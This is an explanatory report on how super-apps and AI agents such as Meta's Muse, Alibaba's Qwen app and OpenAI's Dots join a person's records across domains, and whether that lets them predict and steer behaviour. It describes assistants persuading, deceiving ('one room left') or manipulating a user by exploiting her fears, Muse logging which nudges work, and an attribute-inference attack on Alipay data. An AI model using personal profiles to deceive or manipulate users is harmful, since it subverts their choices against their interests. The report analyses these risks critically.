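# Cross-domain behavioral profiles and the power of recommenders and AI assistants to steer people

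## Cross-domain profiles, prediction and influence

A cross-domain profile joins one person's records from two or more domains, which are areas of life that leave their own records, such as payments, travel, food orders or social contacts. Some companies hold records from several domains about the same person, and AI assistants can now reach even more through the accounts that users connect to them. Does joining the records make a system better at predicting a person? If so, does better prediction make the system better at changing what that person believes, buys or does?

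Lin, an invented office worker, uses one company's services for nearly everything. The payment service records her rent, her payday and a run of pharmacy bills. The travel service shows a train ticket to her parents' town every second Friday. The food-delivery service records what she orders for dinner, when and to which address, and the messaging service holds a message telling her sister that she may leave her job. Any one of these records supports some guess about Lin, and together they may support a better one.

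Suppose the company correctly predicts that Lin will book a hotel next weekend. The prediction alone does not change what she does. The company's recommender, the system that chooses or ranks what a user sees, could influence her choice by putting one hotel at the top of her screen. Its assistant, a conversational AI system that answers a user and may act through the user's accounts, could do so by suggesting that hotel and offering to book it. Either would be personalization if the company used information about Lin to decide what to show or tell her.

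### Systems that hold or reach the records

Super-apps, such as China's WeChat and Alipay, are the clearest case of cross-domain profiling. A super-app combines many services in one app, including payment, transport, food delivery and messaging. Outside businesses can add to it through mini-apps, small programs that each run one service inside the super-app. Each person uses one account for everything, so the operator does not have to guess whether a food order and a train trip belong to the same person. Prediction models often use a condensed version of such records. Alipay, for instance, turns them into user embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize each person's activity.

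Advertising networks have a harder time building cross-domain profiles. They gather records from websites and apps that other companies run and have to match those records using email addresses, device identifiers and similar clues, so some of the matches will be wrong.

With an assistant, users link their own records by connecting their accounts. An assistant with access to Lin's inbox and bank account could combine the data from both even if her email provider and bank never shared any. It also talks to her and can place her orders, so the same system that reads her records could influence her. Three assistants in use in 2026 give an idea of the scale.

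The Qwen app, from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, comes closest to a super-app. In January Alibaba (2026) linked it to Taobao (shopping), Taobao Instant Commerce (food and fast delivery), Alipay (payments), Fliggy (travel) and Amap (maps). Users can order a meal and confirm the payment without leaving the conversation, or have the app plan and book a trip. In May Alibaba (2026) gave the app access to the full catalog of more than 4 billion products on Taobao and its sister site Tmall. Alibaba said the app uses a shopper's order history to make recommendations and helps shoppers discover "latent needs" in everyday conversation. It also planned to alert users when something they buy regularly is running low.

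The only personal records Alibaba named as inputs to these suggestions are order history and the conversation itself. This does not establish that a user's train journeys affect the dinner suggestions. An app can operate several services without joining their records into one profile, though connecting the services makes joining the records easier.

Alibaba counted more than 100 million monthly users of its Qwen app in January. In August, its management said that a cumulative total of 250 million people had tried AI shopping for the first time through the app. In November, the Tencent News reporter 饶 (2026) wrote in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that the app covered more than 20 kinds of service, but cautioned that the rate of completed tasks and the effect on sales still needed checking.

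Muse is a personal agent that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched in the United States in September 2026. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta (2026), it can read email, fill in forms and book travel, and it asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. Users choose which apps it can access. It keeps details a user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions, and it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Сизов (2026) reported on a Ukrainian news site, in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, that Muse also uses a connector for purchases from Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts.

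More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people used it regularly. A few weeks after launch, more than 4 million people were using Muse in some way each week and more than 3 million were giving it at least one prompt, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Later in October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily, Сизов reported.

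TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) gives the most detailed account of Muse's profiles, based on the agent's internal instructions. Users can open these files themselves. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and people who appear in the user's chats and emails, including people who have never used Muse. The pages cover how people met, what interests they share and what they have quarreled over. Muse also infers the user's unstated goals and tracks which prompts work. One example in the instructions reads: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

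Meta did not dispute these findings. It told TIME that users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. Meta also says that its advertising systems do not receive users' conversations with Muse or the data on the virtual computer. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta can by default use the queries that people make to its models, but users can switch this off. Meta's policy is different for the separate Meta AI app, where its disclosure lists ads among the products that the app's data helps to provide and improve.

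OpenAI's Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learn the user's preferences and way of thinking. A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory of the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

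On December 2, 2026, OpenAI lowered the minimum subscription price for access to Dots from $100 to $20 a month and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Subscribers in the US can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the whole company, but Dots come only with certain paid and institutional plans, so they must reach considerably fewer people.

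### When a second domain adds information

Information theory gives an exact condition for when joining records can help prediction. Let Y be the thing to predict, say whether Lin will repay a loan, and let A and B be her records from two domains. Uncertainty about Y has a standard measure, entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(Y;A) is the average amount by which learning A lowers this uncertainty, so I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. For two domains the following identity holds:

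I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B|A)

To see why, start with the total reduction in uncertainty, H(Y) − H(Y|A,B), then subtract H(Y|A) and add it back. This splits the total into the reduction from learning A, H(Y) − H(Y|A), and the further reduction from learning B once A is known, H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,B). The second part, written I(Y;B|A), is the value of the second domain, and it cannot be determined just from how well B predicts Y on its own.

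At one extreme, B copies A. Suppose Lin pays for every dinner through the payment service, and the food-delivery service logs the same orders at the same times and prices. Then I(Y;B|A) = 0, and the joined profile predicts no better than either set of records alone. An analyst who tested only the delivery records would find them exactly as predictive as the payment records for those dinners, and might wrongly conclude that joining the two would improve prediction a lot.

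At the other extreme, neither domain helps predict an outcome alone, but the two together determine it. Let A be 1 if Lin's phone is at home at dinner time and 0 if it is at her office. Let B be 1 if her dinner order goes to her home and 0 if it goes to the office. Treat A and B as independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. When Y is 1, Lin is in one place and the meal is going to the other, so she has presumably bought dinner for somebody else. Knowing only her location or only the delivery address leaves Y at fifty-fifty, so I(Y;A) = I(Y;B) = 0. Someone who knows both can work out Y exactly, so I(Y;B|A) = 1 bit, which is all of the uncertainty about Y.

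In practice, Lin will mostly send food to wherever she is. Suppose her phone's location and the delivery address match nine times in ten, equally often at home and at the office. The uncertainty about Y is then only about 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually no. Neither record alone reduces that uncertainty, but the two together still remove it completely.

Most pairs of domains presumably fall between these extremes, and the mathematics doesn't determine where. I(Y;B|A) is never negative, so a second domain could not make predictions worse if the patterns were known perfectly. But a real model has to learn the patterns from a limited number of people. With more inputs, it can pick up coincidences that don't hold for other people, and its predictions can get worse.

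Researchers therefore measure the gain directly with ablations, in which they remove one input or component of a model and see how much performance falls. A common measure of performance is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a lender's model with an AUC of 0.75 gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random repayer about three times in four. Other studies report percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages or between two scores on a 0 to 100 scale. A rise from 20% to 30% is 10 percentage points, though it is also a 50% increase.

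When domains overlap, an ablation can understate how much a domain reveals about a person. If B duplicates A, removing either one does not worsen the model's predictions, but removing both may ruin them. A small drop after removing one domain means only that the other inputs make up for it.

### Why prediction is not steering

A company that wants to change behavior needs a different quantity from the one a prediction model supplies. Uplift is how much an action changes the probability that a particular person does something:

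uplift(x) = P(act | treated, x) − P(act | untreated, x)

Here x is what the system knows about the person. "Treated" comes from medical trials and means that the person received the action, such as a coupon, a message or a higher place in a ranking. Uplift can be negative, as when a reminder about a subscription prompts a customer to cancel it.

Imagine a food-delivery company with 1,000 customers and 300 coupons to give away.

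| Group | Customers | Chance of ordering without a coupon | Chance with a coupon | Uplift | Extra orders if the whole group gets coupons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 300 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Waverers | 300 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Others | 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If the company sends its 300 coupons to the people most likely to buy, the coupons go to the regulars and bring in 6 extra orders. Sending them to the waverers instead would bring in 30. It would also cost the company less, because the waverers would redeem only 90 coupons, compared with 276 for the regulars, assuming that everyone who orders with a coupon redeems it.

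A model that ranks the three groups by their chance of ordering without a coupon predicts who will order with an AUC of about 0.90, which many analysts would be happy with. But the company needed to know whose decision a coupon would change, and more accurate predictions of who will order would not necessarily have helped.

Data from a second domain can improve targeting without improving prediction. Suppose payment records divide the waverers into two groups of 150, people who also buy from a rival delivery service and people who mostly cook. Without a coupon, both groups order with probability 0.20, so the payment records don't improve the forecast. With a coupon, suppose the probability rises to 0.40 for the rival's customers and stays at 0.20 for the cooks, which still averages to the 0.30 in the table. A company that joins the two domains can then get all 30 extra orders by sending 150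 coupons to the rival's customers. A domain can also greatly improve the forecast without revealing anything about who responds to a coupon.

Estimating uplift is also harder than ordinary prediction. Lin either gets the coupon this evening or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The standard remedy is to choose at random who receives the action and compare them with similar people who did not receive it. For this purpose, a log of past actions and responses may be more useful to a company than background records from another domain.

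Muse's notes on its users look like a step toward such a log. A note that somebody responds better to nudges late in the evening records a reaction to something the agent did, which a purchase history does not. But it doesn't measure uplift, because the user may run errands after 10 PM anyway and might have done the task without a nudge. To measure uplift, the agent would have to withhold the nudge on randomly chosen evenings and compare how often the user did the task with and without it. TIME also reported that Muse agents pass on lessons with identifying details removed, for example about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta says that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not share them directly between users' machines. With lessons from millions of people, a company could learn a lot about which nudges work, even if it had little data on each user.

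Steering means changing a person's choices or beliefs in a direction that someone else has chosen, by fair or unfair means. Uplift measures the effect of one action on one thing a person does. Steering also requires a goal and a system that works toward it, either because an operator told it to or because training rewarded it for the result. Сизов reported that Meta intends to keep Muse free for most users and take a percentage of the commerce that passes through it. This would give Meta a financial interest in whether Lin buys, but it is not evidence that its assistant pushes her to.

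### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Some steering is welcome. Lin may be glad to hear about a better hotel, and a coupon is an open offer that she can ignore. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind paper that tests AI assistants told to steer people's decisions. To separate welcome steering from the kinds people object to, it sorts influence by how it works. Persuasion is influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about the choice. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it forcibly restricts the person's options, and nudging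 changes how the options are arranged.

Suppose Lin's assistant is trying to get her to book a particular hotel. It could point out that the hotel is ten minutes closer to her meeting and show her a map. It could list the hotel first, which would be a nudge. It could claim that one room is left when there are forty, which would be deception. Refusing to release her train ticket until she booked would be coercion. Or it could use what it knows from her messages about her worries at work, wait until she is tired, and play on her fear of arriving late and looking careless. This would be manipulation even if everything the assistant said were true.

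The joined profile could serve nearly all of these kinds of influence. If Lin's records show that she needs a room with step-free access, an honest recommender can suggest a more suitable one. The same records may show when she is least able to think clearly, which a manipulative recommender could exploit. Personalization can therefore support either honest advice or manipulation, and a finding that personal data makes messages more effective does not establish how the data had that effect.

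Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and Akbulut and colleagues draw on two accounts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Robert Noggle describes it as influence that induces a "faulty mental state", such as misplaced fear or guilt. The two accounts agree on most cases but disagree about influence that the person can see, such as a guilt trip that works on somebody who knows exactly what is going on. On the first account, an app that tells Lin why she is seeing a hotel has largely avoided manipulating her, but on Noggle's account the explanation may make little difference if the pressure still works.

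Manipulation can harm a person through its process or its outcome. Process harm is the wrong done by the way the influence works. Akbulut and colleagues adopt an account on which manipulation always involves process harm, because it subverts the person's own deliberation. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds and the new belief or action goes against the person's interests. If Lin sees through the claim about the last room and books elsewhere, she has suffered only process harm. The same is true if she believes the claim and the hotel happens to suit her better than her first choice. If she believes it and overpays, she has suffered both. A bad outcome can also occur without manipulation, as when she follows honest advice and has a miserable weekend.

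### From records to harm

Between Lin's joined records and any harm to Lin there are four links, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

Studies of prediction use behavioral records to infer a trait or forecast an action. They are evidence about joined profiles only if they compare predictions from one domain with predictions from several. If a study predicts people's income from payments, travel and food orders together, without a single-domain comparison, its accuracy may come from the payment data alone.

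To go from predicting behavior to measuring uplift (how much an intervention changes that behavior), researchers have to intervene with some people and compare them with others they left alone. The most useful design here sends both groups the same kind of message but uses personal data to tailor it for only one. Otherwise, the effect of the data gets mixed up with the effect of being contacted.

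Moving from uplift to steering raises the questions of whether a system uses such effects to move people toward a goal, and whether it will learn to do so without being instructed. Researchers can give an assistant a hidden goal and observe what users choose. Mathematical models and simulations can show when a recommender that learns from clicks or approval would start to change its users' preferences, although simulation results are only as reliable as the assumptions made about users.

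A measured change in belief or behavior is not enough to show that steering caused harm. Showing harm also requires evidence of how the influence worked, or evidence that the person ended up worse off. Whether people end up worse off is difficult to test directly because researchers cannot ethically inflict serious losses on participants, so experiments rely on small stakes and substitutes for those losses.

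Few studies cover more than one of these links, and few vary the number of domains and measure influence in the same experiment. To do both, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender that sees one domain, a recommender that sees several, or no recommendations. Both recommenders would have the same goal and choose from the same offers. The difference between the first two groups would be the influence added by combining the records.

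## What mini-app, payment and location records reveal about a person

A super-app's operator can work out personal facts about its users from records that look harmless. In *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the mini-apps that Alipay users opened and the buttons they tapped to infer each person's gender, age group and type of city, and whether the person owned property, owned a vehicle, was married or had children. Alipay has more than 1.3 billion users and is run by Ant Group, which employs four of the paper's eleven authors. Outsiders can see the data only under a confidentiality agreement.

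### Two records of what people do in a super-app

The first record, which Cai and colleagues call mini-app usage history, lists up to 200 mini-apps that a person used recently. It gives each one's category, such as travel or parenting, and the number of times the person opened it in the past 30 days. The other record, operation history, covers 100 seconds of tapping in half-second steps. For each step, it gives the number of the button the user tapped, or a zero if the user tapped nothing. Neither record contains names, sums of money or anything the user typed.

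Alipay does not have to add any tracking to get these records. Mini-apps run on web technology, so each tap sends the button's name and number to the operator's servers. Cai and colleagues consider an attacker who works for the operator, perhaps in advertising or lending. Company rules bar this employee from seeing sensitive data such as users' finances, but not the interaction records, because the company does not class them as sensitive. The researchers read the privacy policies of 31 super-apps. Only WeChat's mentioned mini-app usage history, and none mentioned taps.

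The inferred facts would be valuable because few people volunteer them. Only 6.2% of Alipay's users had given their marital status, and 5.8% had said whether they owned property.

### How the inference works

To train a model, the attacker needs some users whose attributes are already known. Cai and colleagues assume the attacker would find these users in a leaked database and match them to Alipay accounts by phone number. They did not do this in their experiment. Instead, volunteers shared their location and stated their other attributes, which Alipay's engineers checked against company records.

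The researchers then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models, to predict an attribute from the two histories. They trained it on only 200 users, with five samples of behavior from each.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the researchers used another 200 users to correct the model's confidence. The network gives each possible answer i a score oᵢ. The corrected confidence in the top answer is:

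C = max exp(oᵢ/t) / Σ exp(oⱼ/t)

The researchers fit a single number, the temperature t, so that confidence matches accuracy. Answers with 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. Suppose the network gives "owns a vehicle" a score of 4 for Lin and "does not" a score of 1. With t = 1, its confidence that she owns one is 95%. With t = 2, the answer is the same, but the confidence falls to 82%.

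Finally, the attacker runs the model on everyone else and keeps only the predictions with at least 90% confidence. The rest count as unknown, as Lin would with t = 2. An attacker who wants to sell something to vehicle owners can skip most people, because even 1% of a billion users is 10 million.

Alipay invited 38.4 million active users to take part, and 288,895 (less than 1%) agreed. Excluding people who withheld an attribute or whose answers did not match the company's records left 219,826 users. The researchers tested the model on all but 400 of them. The sample resembled China's population in age, gender and the other attributes, but people who agree to share their data may still use the app differently from people who refuse.

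### How accurate the inferences were

Across the seven attributes, the model's top answer was right 65.2% of the time on average. Cai and colleagues compare this with picking an answer at random, which would be right about 44% of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer is a tougher baseline. For example, 79% of the sample had no vehicle, so answering "no vehicle" for everyone would be right 79% of the time. Averaged over the seven attributes, this rule would be right about 55% of the time, so the model did about 10 percentage points better by using behavioral records.

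The model did far better on the samples where its confidence was high:

| Attribute | Possible answers | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | Share of samples with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50.3% | 11.0% | 97.7% |
| Type of city | 3 | 43.4% | 12.0% | 97.3% |
| Age group | 4 | 38.0% | 23.9% | 98.6% |
| Owns property | 2 | 51.4% | 4.9% | 99.0% |
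| Owns a vehicle | 2 | 79.0% | 14.7% | 91.9% |
| Married | 2 | 69.7% | 19.9% | 93.5% |
| Has children | 2 | 53.6% | 25.8% | 91.3% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 95.5% is the average for these high-confidence samples, which make up 16.1% of the total. Based on the published numbers, accuracy on the remaining samples would be just under 60%, not much better than always guessing the most common answer.

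Among the high-confidence users, Cai and colleagues found that vehicle owners opened the oil company Sinopec's fueling mini-app 3.1 times on average, while people without a vehicle hardly ever opened it. People without a vehicle used a shared-bicycle mini-app 12.5 times, compared with 2.6 times for owners. Property owners paid household bills, while people without property browsed rental listings. Users over 65 pressed the Back button more often than younger people, which the researchers attributed to hitting the wrong button.

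Accuracy was 65.2% with usage history and taps together, 61.1% with usage history alone and 54.4% with taps alone. Taps alone were about as accurate as always giving the most common answer, yet adding them to the usage history raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points.

However, the usage history alone covers fuel, rent, shopping and schooling, so this is not a comparison between one domain and several. To measure what combining those domains adds, researchers would need to remove one, such as all the travel mini-apps, and see how much the results change, much as Alipay's engineers have done with the data sources behind its user embeddings.

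Longer records helped only up to a point. Cutting both histories from 200 entries to 100 reduced accuracy by 5.4%, but doubling them to 400 raised it by only 0.2%.

Cai and colleagues considered two defenses and rejected both without testing them. Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's data stands out, could distort the records the app relies on. Trusted hardware, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip, would cost too much for an app with hundreds of millions of users. After the researchers contacted all 31 companies, four promised to update their privacy policies. Developers also offered to store the interaction records for less time. The test with shorter histories suggests that keeping less data would make the inferences somewhat less accurate, although the test shortened the model's input, not the storage period.

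### Personality from spending and phone use

Models infer personality much less well than vehicle ownership. Owning a vehicle leaves almost direct evidence, such as visits to a fueling mini-app, while personality does not. Most of this research on personality uses the Big Five, a standard set of traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability).

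In 2019 Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, combined two million bank and card transactions with questionnaire answers from 2,193 users of a British money-management app. Their model predicted traits from the share of each person's spending in each of 279 categories, along with groups of similar merchants. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation averaged 0.15 for the Big Five personality traits and was 0.33 for materialism, which has more to do with spending.

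A correlation is easier to judge as a bet on two people. If predicted and actual scores together follow a bell curve, the chance of correctly picking which of two random people scores higher on a trait is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.15 gives 55%, and 0.33 gives 61%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The correlations are weak partly because the questionnaire measured each Big Five trait with just two questions. After a statistical correction for this measurement error, they rise to 0.21 and 0.42.

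Gladstone and colleagues also tried adding age and gender to the spending data. Averaged over the Big Five, materialism and self-control, the correlation was 0.19 with spending alone, 0.11 with age and gender alone, and 0.20 with both, so age and gender added almost nothing.

Tovanich and Centellegher (2021), in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, used the transactions of 1,306 bank customers and added measures of timing, such as whether purchases came in bursts. They too inferred materialism and self-control more accurately than the Big Five traits, of which they could infer only extraversion and neuroticism with reasonable accuracy.

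A phone records several areas of a person's life, so researchers can compare them. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) logged the phone use of 624 volunteers in Germany for 30 days. They sorted the data into six classes: communication and social behavior, music, app use, movement, overall phone activity, and the balance of day and night activity. Predictions using all six classes correlated with measured personality scores at 0.37 for extraversion, 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. A correlation of 0.37 means correctly picking the more extraverted of two people about 62% of the time. The model failed to predict agreeableness, with a correlation of 0.05.

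Stachl and colleagues then trained models on all 64 possible combinations of the six classes, including none, and measured performance with R², the share of the differences between people that a model explains. For the Big Five, including communication data raised R² by an average of 0.027, app use by 0.014, day and night activity by 0.013, overall phone activity by 0.006, and music by 0.001. Including movement lowered it by 0.001.

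So adding a domain does not always help, even when the records are known to belong to the same person. The models had 1,821 measurements for only 624 people, so the location data may mostly have added coincidental patterns. The volunteers were also young, averaging about 24, and movement might be more revealing in a broader group. The figures are averages over all combinations, so readers can't tell from them whether two particular classes complement each other.

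Stachl and colleagues expected that adding outside data such as purchase histories would "almost certainly" improve accuracy. That is plausible for purchases, but their result for movement is a reason to test the expectation.

### Singling a person out

Other researchers have measured how easily someone could find one person's records in a dataset that has no names. Their percentages are much higher than those for personality, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence that the data reveal almost everything about a person.

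In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues analyzed three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. For each person, they picked some payments at random, noted only the shop and the day, and counted how many people in the dataset matched all of them. Four payments were enough to single out 90% of people. If a coworker with access to the dataset knows that Lin went to a certain pharmacy on Monday and a certain bookshop on Tuesday, and only one card was used at both shops on those days, the coworker can look up all her other payments.

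Making the data less precise gave people only limited protection. The researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and gave only approximate prices. Knowing four of a person's payments was then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but knowing ten was enough to single out more than 80%.

Location records give similar results. In 2013 de Montjoye and other colleagues found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. Critics replied that the percentage would fall sharply in larger datasets, which are more likely to include someone else with the same movements. One critic, Khaled El Emam, estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of about 20 million.

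*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this objection on the phone records of a million people. Three known points were enough to make 98% of people unique in a sample of 100,000, and 93% in the full million. The paper's statistical model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. A mathematical lower bound, which needs fewer assumptions, is only 22%, so the true figure for a whole country is uncertain. The paper also checked El Emam's method. Starting from 200,000 people with two known points each, the method predicted that 30% of a million people would be unique, but the actual figure was about 70%.

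The share also varies by place. In mobile phone data from Shenzhen, China, four points were enough to single out nearly 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

These percentages are high because there are many possible combinations of places and times. With 10,000 shops and about 90 days, there are 900,000 possible pairs of shop and day, and few people share more than a couple of them. Singling someone out relies on details that people do not have in common, while inferring a trait requires a pattern that many people with the trait share. For example, a random customer number would single out every customer, but a model could not use it to learn who is married.

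Knowing someone's traits also does little to single them out. The seven attributes in the Alipay study have 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 possible combinations. Somebody who knew all seven without error would still be left, on average, with about 570 people in the sample, or about 3.4 million of Alipay's 1.3 billion users.

### Linking records from different sources

Singling people out offers a way to build cross-domain profiles from records that carry no names. Alipay does not need to do this because each user has a single account. Separate companies that lack a shared identifier, such as a phone number, have to match events that appear in both sets of records. If Lin pays at a café at the moment her phone connects to the antenna next door, her bank and her phone company both have a record of the visit. A few such visits could link the two sets of records. But if one company holds only her music history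 and another only her pharmacy bills, with no identifier or event in common, there is no way to tell that the records belong to the same person, even if each record is unique.

Anonymous records can be linked to people by matching them with other data. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how researchers used the film site IMDb to identify users in an anonymous set of Netflix ratings. It also notes that paparazzi photos showing cab numbers make it possible to track celebrities in New York taxi data.

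However, matching is usually harder than the uniqueness figures suggest. De Montjoye and colleagues took the payments they treated as known from the dataset itself, so every one was correct and present in the data. An outsider may have the wrong date, or know about a purchase that Lin made in cash, which the payment records would not include. Less precise knowledge also identifies fewer people. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, someone who knew the home and work addresses of a phone network's users could identify at most 35% of them from the two antennas each person used most.

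Matches can also go out of date. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, which covers 3.5 million people in 33 countries, treats the set of apps a person uses as a fingerprint. These fingerprints change over the year as people take up new apps and abandon others. A person's list of mini-apps presumably changes in the same way.

### Forecasting what someone does next

A forecast predicts a particular action at a later time, such as whether Lin will take the train next Friday. To test one fairly, researchers give a model the records up to a certain date and compare its predictions with what people did afterwards. The studies of Alipay users, spending and phone use instead tested their models on new people, so their results do not show how well the same records would predict anyone's next action.

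A good forecast may not involve traits. A rule that repeats Lin's regular train trips would predict the next one well, and knowing that she is extraverted would hardly improve the prediction. *Sequences of purchases in credit card data reveal lifestyles in urban populations* cites earlier evidence that consumers' habits are also highly predictable. A model that draws on several domains should therefore have to predict better than a rule based on the person's own routine, which may need data from only one.

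Joined records might be more useful for predicting events that don't follow a routine, such as running into debt. *Money Walks*, an analysis of 386,610 card transactions by 10,000 bank customers, found that where and when people paid was related to overspending, late payment and financial trouble. Such a relationship can be used for forecasting only if the spending pattern comes first and the model still works on later months. *Predicting financial trouble using call data* makes a cross-domain prediction, using phone logs to predict a financial problem. That could matter to a lender whose applicants have phones but no credit history.

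## Alipay's combined user profiles and their use in lending

Ant Group combines its records about each Alipay user into one profile, which it uses for marketing, fraud detection and lending. *Query as Anchor* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the system, which covers hundreds of millions of people, and reports a two-week live test in which the profiles changed how much people borrowed.

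### From 90 days of records to 128 numbers

The system draws on six kinds of record from the past 90 days: payment bills, mini-app use, the paths a user takes through Alipay's pages, a list of apps, searches inside Alipay, and a table of structured features. According to *Transferable and Forecastable User Targeting Foundation Model* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the table in an earlier Ant system included consumption records and financial irregularities. A single kind of record can span several domains. Lin's bills alone would cover her rent, train tickets, dinners and pharmacy purchases.

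To build Lin's embedding, the system first uses a text-encoding model to convert each event, such as a payment for a train ticket, into a list of numbers. A small network trained for that kind of record then adjusts the list. The system averages the lists within each kind of record, which gives one summary of her bills, another of her searches and so on. It also merges these into an overall summary of Lin. A small language model with half a billion parameters takes in the summaries as if they were words in a sentence, followed by a written question, for example about her travel habits, and a special marker. The model's output at the marker, a list of 128 numbers, is her embedding for that question.

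To train the model, Ant's engineers built about 100 million examples, each pairing a user's records and a question with an answer. Some questions are about what the user is likely to do next, and the answer summarizes what the user then did. For the rest, a large language model picked the ten most relevant of 72 everyday topics, such as financial planning and health management, wrote questions about the user and answered them from the user's records. It then checked its answers against the records. In one made-up sample, the records include subway fares, parking fees and six train tickets, but no flights. The answer is that the user owns a car, drives it only short distances and prefers cheap travel. Yuan and colleagues do not report checking such conclusions with the users.

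Training moves each user's embedding toward the embedding of the right answer and away from those of other answers. In simplified form, it minimizes:

loss = −log [ exp(s(u,a)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(u,aⱼ)/τ) ]

Here u is the embedding of the user and question, a is the embedding of the right answer, and the sum runs over all the answers in a batch. The similarity s is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and the constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a batch has two answers, τ is 0.1, and Lin's embedding has a similarity of 0.8 with her own answer and 0.6 with the other. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the two similarities were equal, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. This part of the training mattered most. Without it, the average AUC on ten test tasks fell from 0.810 to 0.767.

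### Why a new use costs little

Alipay can use one profile for many purposes with little extra computation because Lin's records come before the question in the language model's input. The model processes the input in order, and each position can draw only on what came before it, so the processed form of the records is the same whatever the question. Alipay can compute that form once, store it and reuse it, processing only the few words of each new question. Because the question comes last, the model can still pick out different information from the records for a question about travel than for one about debt.

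Alipay refreshes the embeddings every day on 100 graphics processors, re-encoding only the kinds of record with new activity. According to Yuan and colleagues, a new use needs one extra processor, while a separate system for it would need another 100. Because adding a use takes so little extra hardware, even one of modest value is worth adding.

A written instruction does not always help, however. *Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings from a related Ant system with and without one. The instruction slightly raised AUC on three tasks and lowered it on three others, for example from 0.8525 to 0.8380 for food preferences. Gao and colleagues suggest that an imprecise instruction makes the model discard useful information.

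Ant's engineers therefore also tune the system for each task. They add six lists of numbers to the input and train only these on users whose answers are known. In the newest system, tuning raised the average AUC from 0.8104 to 0.8225.

### Ten predictions of uneven quality

Yuan and colleagues tested the tuned embeddings on ten yes-or-no predictions, with about 500,000 users for each. The last column gives the best result from four earlier systems for building user embeddings, including the one by Dou and colleagues.

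| What the model predicts | AUC | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Ant Forest, Alipay's tree-planting game | 0.9716 | 0.9614 |
| Link to money laundering | 0.9439 | 0.9235 |
| Link to fraud | 0.9242 | 0.9203 |
| Interest in value-for-money offers | 0.9194 | 0.8544 |
| Interest in takeout | 0.8811 | 0.8528 |
| Response to brand campaigns | 0.8535 | 0.7294 |
| Logging in | 0.8443 | 0.9509 |
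| Activity in Alipay's interest community | 0.6678 | 0.6515 |
| Sensitivity to big sales | 0.6350 | 0.6202 |
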